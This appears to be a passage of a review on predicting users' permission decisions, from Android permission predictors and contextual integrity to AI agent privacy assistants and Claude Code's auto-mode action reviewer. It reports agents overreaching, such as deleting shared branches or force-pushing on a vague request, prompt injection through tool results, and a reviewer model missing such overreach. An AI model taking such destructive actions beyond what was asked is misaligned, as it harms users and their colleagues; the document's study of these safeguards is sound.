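Removing the harmless prompts might help, because bad requests would then make up more of what the user sees. Yan's results don't suggest that this alone makes people better at refusing. With automated review, 7 of every 10 prompts were overreach, compared with 7 of 18 when people ruled on everything, yet people refused slightly less of the overreach. Bad requests were common in both groups, so the result doesn't show whether filtering would help someone who now sees one bad request in a thousand prompts.

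## Predicting a phone user's answer from context

If people answer prompts badly when they see too many, a system might do better to predict their answers and ask only when a prediction is uncertain. Researchers built systems like this for phones about a decade ago. Predicting well requires knowing why someone allows a request at one moment and refuses the same request at another. Some of the researchers looked for the reasons in contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy.

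### Five parameters and a norm

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, whereas people often describe it as secrecy or control over one's own data. Under this definition, a patient who describes symptoms to a doctor loses no privacy, because doctors need to know about symptoms, but the same details would breach the patient's privacy if they reached an advertiser.

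Whether a flow is appropriate depends on norms, which are like rules but may be unwritten or approximate, and may vary between cultures. Norms belong to social contexts such as healthcare, education or work, each with its own roles and purposes. Colleagues don't ask one another about their salaries, for example, but a landlord expects to see a tenant's finances. A complete norm specifies five parameters:

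- the subject, or the person the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, which Privacy in Context's *Interactive Glossary* describes as the condition that governs the flow

Transmission principles include the subject's consent, confidentiality, a legal requirement and a sale. Nissenbaum uses street cameras to show why this parameter matters. People on a street can look back at a passer-by, but not at whoever is watching the recording. A camera's defenders overlook this difference if they argue that any passer-by could see the same people.

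The Lisbon booking includes a flow of this kind. The assistant sends the traveller's passport number and expiry date to the airline, which needs them for the ticket and keeps them confidential. Each row of the table changes only one of the five parameters.

| Parameter | In the booking | Changed to | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The traveller | Marta, whose passport scan is in an old email | Nobody has asked for a ticket for Marta |
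| Sender | The traveller's assistant | The traveller's employer, which has a copy on file | The employer collected the copy for its own records |
| Recipient | The airline | The conference organisers | They can print a name badge without it |
| Type of information | Passport number and expiry date | The whole scan | It also shows a photo, a signature and a place of birth |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for this ticket | In return for a discount, with a right to resell | The details could end up with anyone |

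Most travellers would probably object to most of these changes, but the answers depend on the setting. For example, an employer that books all its staff's travel is a normal sender. A coarse permission to read files and fill in web forms would allow all the changes that involve the assistant. The theory is less useful for an agent's other actions, such as deleting a calendar event, because these do not pass personal information to anyone.

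Nissenbaum treats existing norms as open to criticism. When a new practice breaks a norm, she presumes in favour of the norm, then compares the two by the interests they affect, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the context. Medical confidentiality serves the purposes of healthcare because patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away. But those purposes can also justify telling public health officials about an infectious disease against the patient's wishes.

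In 2006, Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Nissenbaum published a formal version of the theory. As Wijesekera and colleagues summarise it, the model represents what everyone knows as a set of triples (*p*, *q*, *t*), each meaning that *p* knows attribute *t* of *q*. When the airline receives the passport number, the set gains the triple (airline, traveller, passport number). Every party also has a role, and a message may pass only if the norms of the context allow someone in the sender's role to send it to someone in the recipient's role. Nissenbaum's example of such a rule comes from American health law, which lets a patient see psychotherapy notes only if the psychiatrist approves.

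### Turning context into something a phone can measure

A phone has no list of norms to check, so Wijesekera and colleagues looked for signals that might show what role an app was playing. Google Maps acts as a navigator when it guides a driver, but in the background it is closer to a silent listener. The phone can't observe these roles directly, but it can detect whether the app is visible. The researchers also recorded which app was on the screen when another app made a request, as a clue to the wider context. They suggested that people might feel more at risk with a banking app open than with a game.

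The predictor was trained on the 4,224 answers that 131 people gave in the 2017 study. The phones were more likely to ask about requests that apps made often, since those would cause the most prompts in practice. The participants came from a university's research panel, and only 21% of those who completed the final survey had a scientific or technical qualification, so they were not a group of privacy enthusiasts.

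The researchers began with about 16,000 candidate features and kept 20, which fell into three groups. The first described the circumstances of the request, such as the type of permission, the app's visibility and the time of day. The second covered the person's habits, including how they locked the phone, how long they spent on calls and what share of the websites they visited used encryption. The third summarised past answers, including how often the person had refused a given permission to a given app while the app was hidden.

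The predictor was a support vector machine, a program that learns to sort examples into two classes. It treats each request as a point whose coordinates are the features, and finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between allowed and refused requests. For a new request *x*, it computes a score:

score(*x*) = *b* + Σ *αᵢ* *yᵢ* *K*(*xᵢ*, *x*), where *K*(*xᵢ*, *x*) = exp(−*γ*‖*xᵢ* − *x*‖²)

Here *yᵢ* is +1 if someone allowed past request *xᵢ* and −1 if they refused it. *K* is close to 1 when two requests are alike and close to 0 when they are very different. Training sets the weights *αᵢ* and the constant *b*, and the researchers tune *γ*, which controls how quickly *K* falls as requests become less alike. Past answers from similar circumstances therefore count most toward the score. A positive score predicts that the user would allow the request.

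The researchers trained the program on equal numbers of approvals and refusals so that it would not favour the more common answer. They split the data into five parts and tested the program on each part after training it on the other four. The table shows the median share of answers it predicted correctly. Contextuals gave mixed answers, and Defaulters allowed or refused nearly everything.

| Basis for the decision | Contextuals | Defaulters | All users |
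|---|---|---|---|
| Ask on first use | 64.5% | 93.3% | 84.6% |
| Circumstances, plus who the user is | 69.3% | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Circumstances and habits | 69.5% | 95.9% | 83.9% |
| Circumstances and past answers | 75.5% | 99.2% | 92.2% |

Past answers improved the predictions most. The app's name did not help, which Wijesekera and colleagues take as support for the theory, because one app can play several roles. But the records of past answers were partly specific to each app, so the app's identity still influenced the predictions indirectly.

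This version needed 24 answers per person, twice as many as ask-on-first-use. The researchers then tried a method that needed fewer answers. It started with a model trained on the other 130 people and asked the new user only when a combination of app, permission and visibility first came up. After 12 prompts, its median accuracy was 96.8%. They tested it only on answers given after those prompts, so it could not learn from a person's later choices. The program reached its best performance after nine prompts for the average user, because Defaulters needed only about six.

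The 96.8% accuracy combines very different results for the two groups. Predictions were nearly perfect for Defaulters, who are easy to predict because they always give the same answer. For Contextuals, who most need better predictions, the new method matched ask on first use after seven prompts and made 43% fewer errors after twelve, but it was still wrong about 20% of the time.

The program also estimated how likely each prediction was to be right. Ten of the 131 people had at least one prediction with low confidence, and none of the ten was a Defaulter. The program's median accuracy was 60% for these ten and 98% for the rest. A phone could therefore identify the people it predicts badly and go back to asking them on first use.

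### A working version in 2018

In the 2017 study, the researchers ran the predictor only after they had collected the answers. Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues (2018) then built it into Android and let it control what apps received, as described in *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)*. Thirty-seven people used the modified phones for a week in place of their own. Each phone started with a model trained on data from the 131 earlier participants and adapted it using 12 answers from the new user. The model then made decisions automatically, but the phone still showed some questions so that the researchers could check the predictions.

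An app that suddenly loses access to data may crash, which would push people towards allowing everything. The phone therefore often gave apps fake data instead of an error. An app barred from the microphone received a recording of whale song, and one without access to contacts could read only the entries it had created. The phone did not make up telephone numbers, because an invented number might belong to someone.

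Participants' first answers matched their later ones 80% of the time, so ask on first use would have been wrong 20% of the time. The predictor on the phone was right 90.2% of the time, which halves the errors. The paper's summary reports 95% accuracy and 75% fewer errors, but those figures come from a version the researchers later ran on a computer. They attribute the difference to how the phone version did its initial training, and say developers could fix this. Until someone tests the fix on phones, 90% is the better estimate of what a working system achieves.

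Participants needed 12 prompts to train the system, and only four of them saw an extra prompt because the predictor was unsure. With an ask-on-first-use policy, the typical participant would have seen 15 prompts.

Most of the gain came from predicting approvals. Participants refused 24% of the requests they saw, so a system that allowed everything would have matched about three quarters of their answers. The researchers also reported F-scores, where 1 is perfect. An F-score for refusals, for example, would combine the share of predicted refusals that were right with the share of actual refusals that the system predicted.

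| | Ask on first use | Predictor on the phone | Predictor on a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-score for approvals | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| F-score for refusals | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Refusals protect the user's data, but the system became only slightly better at predicting them. Most of the phone version's errors gave apps data that the user wanted to withhold. The fall in total errors therefore probably overstates the gain in privacy.

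Even a small error rate matters because apps make so many requests. The phones logged about 21,000 sensitive requests per person per day. If errors were spread evenly across these requests, a 10% error rate would mean about 2,000 wrong decisions per person per day, although many would repeat the same mistake.

The fake data seems to have kept apps running. The system refused over 2,000 requests per person per day, yet all but two participants had only about three errors a day from apps that had been refused data. Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues, in *Contextual Permission Models for Better Privacy Protection*, take the lack of disruption as a sign that the system withheld only data that apps did not strictly need. That doesn't follow, because an app may keep running on convincing fake data even if it needed the real data. For example, a recording app that captured only silence would be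 a nuisance even if it never crashed.

The sample was also small and somewhat accidental. The researchers handed out 62 phones but got no usable data from 25 of the recipients, mostly because of technical faults. A bug excluded another six people from the measurement of the phone version's accuracy.

The interviews revealed a problem that also affects ask on first use. Of the participants, 31% did not know that their answer to an ordinary Android prompt applies to later requests. One had "expected permissions to be for just that one use". The system therefore uses these people's answers to decide requests they did not know they were answering.

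### Recommending settings to similar users

Another approach is to predict all of a person's preferences from a few questions. For *To Deny, or Not to Deny*, Liu, Andersen and colleagues (2016) first collected the settings of 84 Android users. Their software showed users how often each app had accessed data and, where possible, the likely purpose. During the second week it also sent a daily reminder, so that the final settings would reflect an informed choice. Users refused 19% of the 3,559 permissions that the researchers analysed.

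The researchers then grouped people who had similar settings for the same kinds of app, permission and purpose, which produced seven privacy profiles. One generally permissive profile contained 67 of the 84 people, another contained two people who refused almost everything, and the other five contained the remaining 15 people.

A new user answers at most five yes-or-no questions, which the software picks based on the apps on the phone. For example, it might ask whether apps may use the user's location for advertising. The software then assigns the user to a profile and recommends which permissions to withdraw, and the user can accept or reject each recommendation.

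*Follow My Recommendations* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues), the published version of this work, tested the assistant in a study of 72 people. Users adopted 78.7% of its recommendations. Daily reminders then prompted them to reconsider, but they changed only 5.1% of the settings they had adopted. *It's Automatic* (Spice, 2016) reports that the 49 participants who had the assistant ended the study more comfortable with their settings than the 23 who did not.

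These results are encouraging, but accepting a recommendation is weaker evidence of a preference than making the same choice unprompted. In an earlier trial, 29 of the 51 participants had the assistant. Seven of them accepted every recommendation, and five of those seven said they did so because they trusted the assistant. Thirteen others received no recommendations, mostly because their answers were permissive or they had none of the apps in question. The trial found no statistically significant difference in comfort between people with and without recommendations.

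The profiles also come from a narrow group of users. All 84 of the original users had removed the manufacturer's restrictions from their phones, and 78 were men. The five profiles describe 15 people, or about three each. Liu and colleagues addressed the small sample by repeating their method on an older set of survey answers from 725 people, where using more than about 80 to 100 people improved predictions only slightly. This supports the sample size, but it doesn't show that the profiles would fit a broader range of users.

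A profile produces fixed settings, which Wijesekera and colleagues criticise for ignoring the circumstances of each request. But the user sees a profile's recommendations before they take effect, while the 2018 predictor makes thousands of decisions a day without showing the user each one.

Liu and colleagues also took account of purpose, which the predictor left out. Their users refused 25% of permissions that apps used for targeted advertising but only 13% of those that apps needed for their own functions. Android could not let an app use the location for its maps but not for its adverts, so the assistant could mention purposes only in its explanations.

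### Whether a predicted answer follows a norm

An accurate prediction of a user's answer may still not satisfy contextual integrity. When a user lets an app read the address book, the app receives the details of hundreds of other people. If the user always says yes, a predictor that learns from those answers will keep sharing the details, even though almost none of them are about the user. Nissenbaum rejects the subject's control as the sole test of privacy, but in this case the people whose details are shared have no control at all.

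Wijesekera and colleagues can reasonably reply that they set themselves a narrower task. They think it is probably impossible for a phone to infer the full context of a request, including how an app will use the data. They wanted only to detect when circumstances had changed enough for the same user to answer differently. The user's own past answers are the right data for that task. But succeeding at it shows that context affects people's choices, not that the system enforces social norms.

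Their data casts some doubt on whether shared norms existed for the program to learn. If most people agreed about what apps may do, and the phone's signals captured the circumstances well, then other people's answers should predict a new user's. Without any answers from the new user, the program was right 86% of the time for Defaulters but 56% for Contextuals, barely better than chance. Perhaps people had not yet settled on norms for apps that work in the background, or perhaps the signals missed what mattered to them.

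The signals left out much of the context. Of the five parameters, the phone had information on the type of data and which app would receive it, and it treated the user as both subject and sender. It had no information on which companies the app would pass the data to, under what conditions, or what the app would use the data for. Nissenbaum is increasingly inclined to add the purpose of use as a sixth parameter.

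Even the type of information can be unclear. Nissenbaum notes that raw data such as map coordinates or mouse clicks may seem meaningless, so people have no norms about them until someone infers something from them. The lists of nearby Wi-Fi networks in the 2017 study look trivial, but they can reveal where a phone is. People who did not know this may have answered without considering whether they wanted to share their location.

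A system could also use an app's reason for requesting data as a signal, and 14% of participants in the 2018 test wanted to know that reason. But it is hard to determine reliably. The code analysis Liu and colleagues used found a purpose for only 8.6% of the apps that requested location. Developers can state their own reasons, but Liu and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on the effect. In one study, iPhone users granted more requests that came with a reason, even though they didn't really understand the reasons. In another, people shared more when they saw no explanation.

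Careless answers are a harder problem for any system that learns from prompts. Low confidence in its predictions may reveal people who answer at random, but confidence will be very high for someone who taps "allow" every time, whether or not that person means it.

The 2018 test addresses part of this objection because refusals had consequences. Participants refused far fewer requests than in 2017, at a rate closer to the one that Bonné and colleagues recorded in Android's own dialogs. The predictor still did better than ask-on-first-use, so its advantage did not depend on hypothetical answers. Participants also refused more often after the training period (26%) than during it (20%), whereas fatigue would normally lead to more approvals. But this is weak evidence against fatigue, since the phone selected requests differently in the two periods and showed only about four prompts a day.

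Users can correct a wrong prediction if they notice it. The phones in the 2018 study listed recent decisions and let people override them. When asked, 35 of the 37 participants could use these controls, but during the week only 15 opened the list and six made a setting stricter. Most of those who loosened a setting did so to get an app feature working, which fits Saltzer and Schroeder's warning that people notice mistaken refusals sooner than mistaken grants.

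An app might also learn to make its requests when the predictor is likely to allow them. In their 2017 data, Wijesekera and colleagues tried the combinations of circumstances that an app could control and found no clear way to exploit the predictor. They did not test it against a developer trying to fool it.

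## Predicting a user's answer for an AI agent

The phone predictors only handled resources that Android had already named, such as location and contacts. An agent keeps encountering kinds of data that nobody listed beforehand, such as a visa record, a savings goal or a child's name. A conventional predictor can't handle these until its developers collect users' answers about them and retrain it. Wu and colleagues point out that notable studies of older voice assistants covered only 15 types of data, while their own scenarios for agents involved 142.

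A permission assistant proposed in November 2025 learns from a user's decisions about data and then makes later decisions itself. It predicts what the user would prefer, whereas the automated reviewers in coding agents judge whether an action is dangerous.

### What people would share

Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people in the United States and asked them to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each person saw 20 scenarios in which the assistant needed data to answer a request. For each piece of data, they chose one of four answers: always share, share but ask next time, don't share but ask next time, or never share. Five of the scenarios included data that the tools didn't need, and the researchers warned people to watch for this. The study opened with questions about privacy so that people would think about it before they answered.

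Willingness to share varied a good deal by subject. The last column below is the remainder, which combines the two "ask next time" answers.

| Domain | Always share | Never share | Ask next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% | 41.5% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% | 43.4% |
| Smart home | 41.6% | 9.3% | 49.1% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% | 53.5% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% | 55.8% |
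| Work | 30.8% | 8.6% | 60.6% |
| Social | 30.4% | 8.1% | 61.5% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% | 60.9% |
| All | 33.8% | 10.7% | 55.5% |

A rule for a whole domain would still be too coarse. In the travel scenarios, people chose "always share" for 43.9% of calendar requests but only 17.8% of requests involving cloud storage, where the assistant would find passport scans and visa records. They withheld passport information in 54.0% of cases and a child's name in 65.1%, even when the tool needed them. They disagreed most about account credentials, employment details and driving licence numbers, and least about music and hobbies.

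People also shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought a tool needed it. A predictor that copied these people perfectly would share the unneeded data too, and this would count as correct when tested against their answers.

Wu and colleagues found enough consistency to make prediction worth trying. About 85% of participants allowed everything or refused everything in the entertainment and smart home scenarios. For shopping, finance and travel, where a mistake could cost more, the share was between 32% and 44%. Among pairs of participants, 69.7% had similar preferences for at least 60% of the data types. Some of this similarity would be expected by chance, because people said yes to more than 70% of requests for every tool. Two people who each said yes to 80% of requests at random would agree on 68% of them.

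All of these answers came from a single session of about 18 minutes, with no real data at stake, so their consistency is weak evidence that someone would give the same answer a month later.

### The two parts of the predictor

One part is a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which takes examples of the user's earlier decisions as input. Each example gives the request, the tool, the type of data and the user's answer. The model also receives the user's age range, education and gender, and what they said about privacy and their experience with AI. It predicts whether the user would share the new piece of data and gives a confidence level. Because the examples are part of the input, the model doesn't need retraining when a new kind of data turns up.

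The other part uses collaborative filtering, the method by which a shop recommends books that similar customers liked. The program builds a network that links each user to the requests they have answered. It gives every user and every request a list of numbers, then repeatedly averages each list with those of its neighbours in the network, so that people who answer alike end up with similar numbers. For user *u* and request *r*, with lists **e***ᵤ* and **e***ᵣ*, the score is their dot product:

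score(*u*, *r*) = **e***ᵤ* · **e***ᵣ*

The program predicts a yes if the score is above a threshold, which the researchers set so that it wrongly predicted yes as often as it wrongly predicted no.

As an invented example, suppose the Lisbon traveller's list is (0.9, −0.4) and the threshold is zero. A request to give a hotel the travel dates has the list (1.0, 0.2), so it scores 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.82, and the program allows it. A request to give the hotel a passport scan has the list (0.3, 1.0), so it scores 0.27 − 0.40 = −0.13, and the program refuses it. The program can decide both requests even though this traveller has never answered either, as long as other people have.

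Collaborative filtering can't predict answers about data that no user has been asked about, but the language model can. Wu and colleagues combined them by adding the filter's recommendations to the model's input as text. They included only high-confidence recommendations, which covered 35% of requests, because adding the rest made the predictions worse. The model tended to follow even wrong recommendations.

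### How often the predictions were right

The researchers tested the predictor on 7,563 answers from 181 people, hiding a fifth of the scenarios at a time and predicting the answers to them. The combined version predicted 85.1% of the answers correctly, compared with 84.4% for the language model alone and 83.3% for collaborative filtering alone. Its precision was 92.8%: users wanted to share 92.8% of the data it would have shared.

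People allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests, so a program that approved every request would have been right 69.3% of the time. Without any of the user's past answers, the predictor was right 66.9% of the time, but it was still more useful because it blocked about 69% of the sharing that people didn't want. The next table shows how the predictor improved with more of each user's history. The ranges overlap because some people had answered more usable queries than others. The two approximate figures are calculated from the error rates beside them.

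| Earlier queries | Correct | Unwanted sharing allowed | Wanted sharing refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 2–8 | About 82% | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| 3–12 | About 84% | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

The first one to four queries raised the predictor's accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, mostly because it refused less of the data people wanted to share. Unwanted sharing fell more slowly, so a new user gets convenience sooner than protection. A single query usually involved several pieces of data, so users usually gave more answers than the number of queries.

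The number of wrong grants depends on how many requests are unwanted. The calculation below applies the final error rates to 100 decisions with three mixes of wanted and unwanted requests, starting with the mix in the test.

| Assumed mix of 100 requests | Wrong grants | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 69 wanted, 31 unwanted | 4.7 | 10.2 |
| 90 wanted, 10 unwanted | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| 50 wanted, 50 unwanted | 7.6 | 7.4 |

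With the test's own mix, the assistant would share something the user wanted to keep private in about five of every hundred decisions. The figures in the other two rows are right only if the error rates stay the same when the mix changes, and they may not. An attacker who sends the agent many requests for data could push the mix towards the one in the last row, and Wu and colleagues did not test the predictor against attackers.

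Reported accuracy is 94.4% for high-confidence predictions, but these cover only 25.9% of the decisions. Out of 100 decisions, the assistant would make 26 itself, get one or two of them wrong, and leave 74 to the user. At the eight seconds per decision that Yan measured, the user would spend about ten minutes on those 74, compared with 13 minutes on all 100.

Even this probably overstates the saving, because the test used only "always" and "never" answers, and more than half of the original answers were requests to be asked again. The test also left out people who had given a lasting answer in fewer than five scenarios, who may have been the least willing to delegate. If an assistant followed every request to ask again, and the same proportions held, about 55 of 100 decisions would go straight to the user. The high-confidence predictor would then settle about 12 of the other 45. Yan's participants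 were just as reluctant to commit to lasting rules.

The predictor's accuracy also varied widely between people. It was right every time for 12.7% of users, but averaged 69.7% for the fifth of users it predicted worst. It was right only 49% of the time for one person, who generally shared smart home, travel and health data but refused social, finance and shopping requests, so what the model learned from one group of requests led to wrong predictions about the other. Wijesekera and colleagues also had trouble predicting the answers of phone users whose decisions depended on context.

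Predictions were also least accurate for some of the data that matters most. They were right every time for hobbies and fitness goals, but only 59.1% of the time for payment details and 61.9% for personal identification numbers. In most of these mistakes, the predictor wrongly predicted that people would refuse to share. It did this in 87.5% of the cases where people were willing to share their payment details. Without a check from the user, it might well have stopped the Lisbon assistant from paying for the flight, which is annoying but safer than sharing details the user wanted to keep private.

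o3-mini is an old model by now, and a newer one might do better. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CIDER*, compared 12 models on a harder version of the problem. They showed 169 people scenarios in which someone passes on private information, such as a coach telling a friend about an athlete's medical problem. Each scenario had nine versions, which varied in how much detail they gave and how easily they identified the person. People accepted 74% of the vague, anonymous versions and 29% of the detailed ones that named someone.

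The best model, GPT-5.4, predicted 61.9% of answers correctly without any history and 72.5% after seeing the same person's answers to six other scenarios. That is lower than the 85.1% for Wu and colleagues' predictor, mostly because the questions were harder. People in this study said yes almost exactly half the time, so always predicting yes would score about 50%. With the six answers, GPT-5.4 beat that baseline by about 23 points, while Wu and colleagues' predictor beat its own by about 16.

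Smaller models benefited less from knowing the context. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest, never reached 60%. Guo and colleagues point out that models good at predicting privacy preferences often run on a company's servers, so the user has to send private information there to get good predictions. A model on the user's own device avoids this but makes more mistakes.

### When one answer becomes a rule

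A system can also turn an answer into a rule and apply it to later requests. Suppose the Lisbon traveller lets the assistant give a passport number to the airline. That answer fits at least four rules: share it with this airline, with any airline, with any travel company, or with any booking form. The assistant can't tell from the answer alone which one the traveller had in mind. If a hotel-comparison site asks for the number a month later to hold a room, the assistant would stop and ask under the two narrower rules, but under the two broader ones it would hand the number over, although the traveller may never have considered hotels.

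Language models make this kind of mistake with longer histories too. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a small model predicted that a person would say yes to all nine versions of a message in which a close friend shared details of his own investments, because the person usually said yes when the sender was a trusted contact. The person had rejected all nine. GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake with the coach. It classified another participant as strict about professional confidentiality and predicted nine refusals, but the participant had accepted every version. Guo and colleagues found 433 cases in which a model got every version of a scenario wrong. The model wrongly refused every version in 261 of them and wrongly allowed every version in 64.

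In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system for comparing ways of involving the user. They tested six permission assistants in three scenarios, with three simulated responders answering the prompts instead of people. User input could greatly improve privacy and security, and help from AI could reduce the effort of deciding, but fatigue also affected the results. No design was best throughout. One assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule, and Yan reads the results as showing that a rule that suits one case may not suit a later one.

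Brigham and colleagues give an example of why the user's input matters. Someone emails an agent asking for details of a family reunion. The sender may be a cousin or a stranger, and perhaps only the user knows which. A better predictor wouldn't solve this, because the missing fact isn't in the user's past answers. The simulated responders are weaker evidence, because they can show that a design fails if people behave in a certain way, but not how often people do.

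An answer can also go out of date, for example when a user stops trusting a company. Michael and Roesner criticise two systems that update their rules from the user's decisions but don't let the user prevent or reverse the updates. One is AirGapAgent, an early attempt to protect a user's data from outsiders who talk to the agent.

### Starting from the task

*AirGapAgent* (2024) describes a system that decides what data to share based on the task rather than the user's past answers. Its standard for appropriate disclosure comes from contextual integrity. A model called the minimizer selects the data that the task justifies, and the agent that deals with outsiders receives only that data. An assistant booking a flight might receive the traveller's name, dates and passport number but not their medical records. A fake airline could then trick the agent into revealing the passport number but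 not the medical records, because the agent wouldn't have them.

In tests, the system scored about 90% on both usefulness and privacy, and attacks that cut an ordinary agent's privacy score by about 50% did not defeat it. But the user profiles were synthetic, and a language model decided which disclosures were appropriate, so the privacy score measures agreement with that model's judgement. Real users might have judged differently, and the paper calls for tests against their expectations.

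Later work tries to add the individual user's wishes to this judgement. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026) found that an agent may disclose data that suits the context even when the user's own policy forbids it. Writing the policy into the prompt was unreliable and led agents to both overshare and refuse too much. The paper instead adjusts attention heads, the parts of a model that control how much each word in the input influences the output, and reports fewer errors of both kinds. *PrivacyReasoner* (2026) builds a structured memory of one person's privacy concerns and uses it to simulate that person's reasoning. It did better than the alternatives tested, although a language model graded the results.

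These methods solve different problems. Even without information about the user, a minimizer can withhold data that no reasonable person would send to an airline, but it can't predict whether a particular traveller minds giving the airline a mobile number.

### Whether a predicted yes is consent

Wu and colleagues argue for prediction on practical grounds, since agents need too many pieces of data for anyone to decide on each one. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of thirty experts who saw the problem similarly. People usually consent to one service using their data for one purpose, but an agent's task can branch into many steps and involve companies the user has never heard of. Asking for consent at every step would probably fail, as cookie banners did. The workshop suggested that the agent could instead learn what the user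 wants and ask only when it departs from the expected path. Where to set the threshold for asking is still an open question.

One objection to predicting a user's answer is that a correct guess is not the same as the user giving that answer. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) treats consent as a way for people to set boundaries, and argues that consenting to AI can weaken their ability to set them later, partly because systems use the data people have agreed to share to make predictions that limit their options. A permission assistant could have this effect, since each answer gives it grounds for not asking again, and a user who is no longer asked has fewer chances to reconsider.

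Whether a predictor should answer for a user depends largely on what the user knowingly delegated. Someone who appoints a human secretary accepts that the secretary will make some decisions without asking, and a user could appoint a predictor on the same terms. The user would then have consented to the arrangement rather than to each disclosure. That consent requires the user to understand the arrangement, and many participants in the 2018 phone study misunderstood even ordinary Android prompts. The comparison also doesn't cover a user who chose "ask me next time", because a predictor that decides that user's next request overrides an explicit instruction, however accurate it is.

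The argument is weakest for a new user. Wu and colleagues' predictor has no past answers from that person, so it relies on details such as age, gender, education and general attitudes to privacy. If an agent shares a woman's health data on that basis, it's hard to call that her consent, even if she would have agreed. Jenkins and colleagues also raise the question of bystanders, because predicting the user's answer can't supply a bystander's consent.

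Most of the proposed remedies keep the user involved in some decisions. Wu and colleagues suggest asking the user whenever confidence is low, with thresholds that could differ by user or subject, and excluding from prediction the types of data on which people disagree most. Excluding those types looks more promising than raising the threshold everywhere, because the errors are concentrated in a few kinds of data, such as payment details and identity numbers. A single task may need only one or two of these. In the fine grant for the Lisbon trip, for example, the user already approves the card and the passport at checkout.

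For highly sensitive decisions, Jenkins and colleagues go further, suggesting that ordinary code could block certain actions whatever the model concludes, and that the user might have to authenticate instead of clicking yes or no. This would also stop a wrong prediction from releasing the data. Salerno and colleagues recommend that systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and keep the limits in place when the agent changes its plan.

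Wu and colleagues also want users to be able to revoke permissions and correct the assistant. These controls work better for future requests than for data already sent. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends the user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and tries another. The user may have preferred the second restaurant anyway, but the first still has the address. The assistant could sometimes avoid this problem by sending less personal data. Wu and colleagues note, for example, that a made-up value would sometimes do in place of a child's name.

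## Letting a second model review each action

Automated review also spares the user from answering permission prompts, except when the second model passes an action to the user instead of allowing or blocking it. The second model works from the user's request and a written policy, so it needs no record of the user's past answers. The agent can have a broad permission, such as use of a computer's command line, while the second model still reviews each risky command separately.

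Claude Code's version is called auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on 24 March as a research preview, and by July all users could turn it on.

### One command in Claude Code

Suppose a programmer types "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project's code, and copies may exist both on the programmer's computer and on a server that colleagues share. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks out those that look old, and writes a command to delete them. Anthropic adapted this case from its own log of incidents. Under the design it described in March 2026, the command passes through these steps:

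1. Ordinary code compares the call with an allowlist of tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and with the user's own rules. A match runs at once. Deleting branches doesn't match.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run freely, because the user can check them later through version control. This command isn't a file edit.
3. The command goes to the first stage of the reviewer, which answers only yes or no to blocking. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. If it saw no danger, the command would run.
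4. The first stage flags the command, so the same model looks again, this time reasoning before it answers. It should block the command, because the request was vague, nobody can reverse the deletion, and the user may have meant only the local copies.
5. The agent receives the refusal and the reason, with an instruction to find a safer way. It might delete only the local copies, or ask.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might lead the reviewer to a bad decision, and the tool results, which might contain planted instructions. A separate program scans the tool results and warns the agent about suspicious text. When Anthropic tried including both the explanations and the tool results, the reviewer got worse at spotting overreach. A version that saw only the tool calls missed the least overreach, but it blocked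 actions users had plainly asked for.

Hiding the results makes some actions harder to judge. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent supplies a job number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

Auto mode also suspends the user's broadest rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands run without review. Narrow rules, such as one for a code formatter, stay active, and the broad ones return when the user leaves auto mode.

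Control returns to the user after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This stops an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. It also helps when the reviewer keeps blocking legitimate work because it lacks information about the user's systems.

### Error rates at each stage

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases of overreach that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

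| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreach missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first has flagged, so it can release those actions but can't block any that the first let through. Based on the table, it released about 95% of the harmless calls that the first stage had flagged, along with about 11% of the overreach.

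Anthropic accepted that trade-off because false blocks add up. With a false-block rate of 8.5%, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 235 calls on average. With a rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 calls. A single false block usually requires only one retry.

The 17% is about nine cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The figure may also make the reviewer look better than it is, because Anthropic used the same 52 cases to tune the first stage and the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

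In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but took a general request as consent to a specific destructive act. One user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of changes to a project, and the reviewer took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. A reviewer could similarly take a traveller's request to "sort out my hotel" as consent to cancel a non-refundable booking. In other cases, the reviewer treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one.

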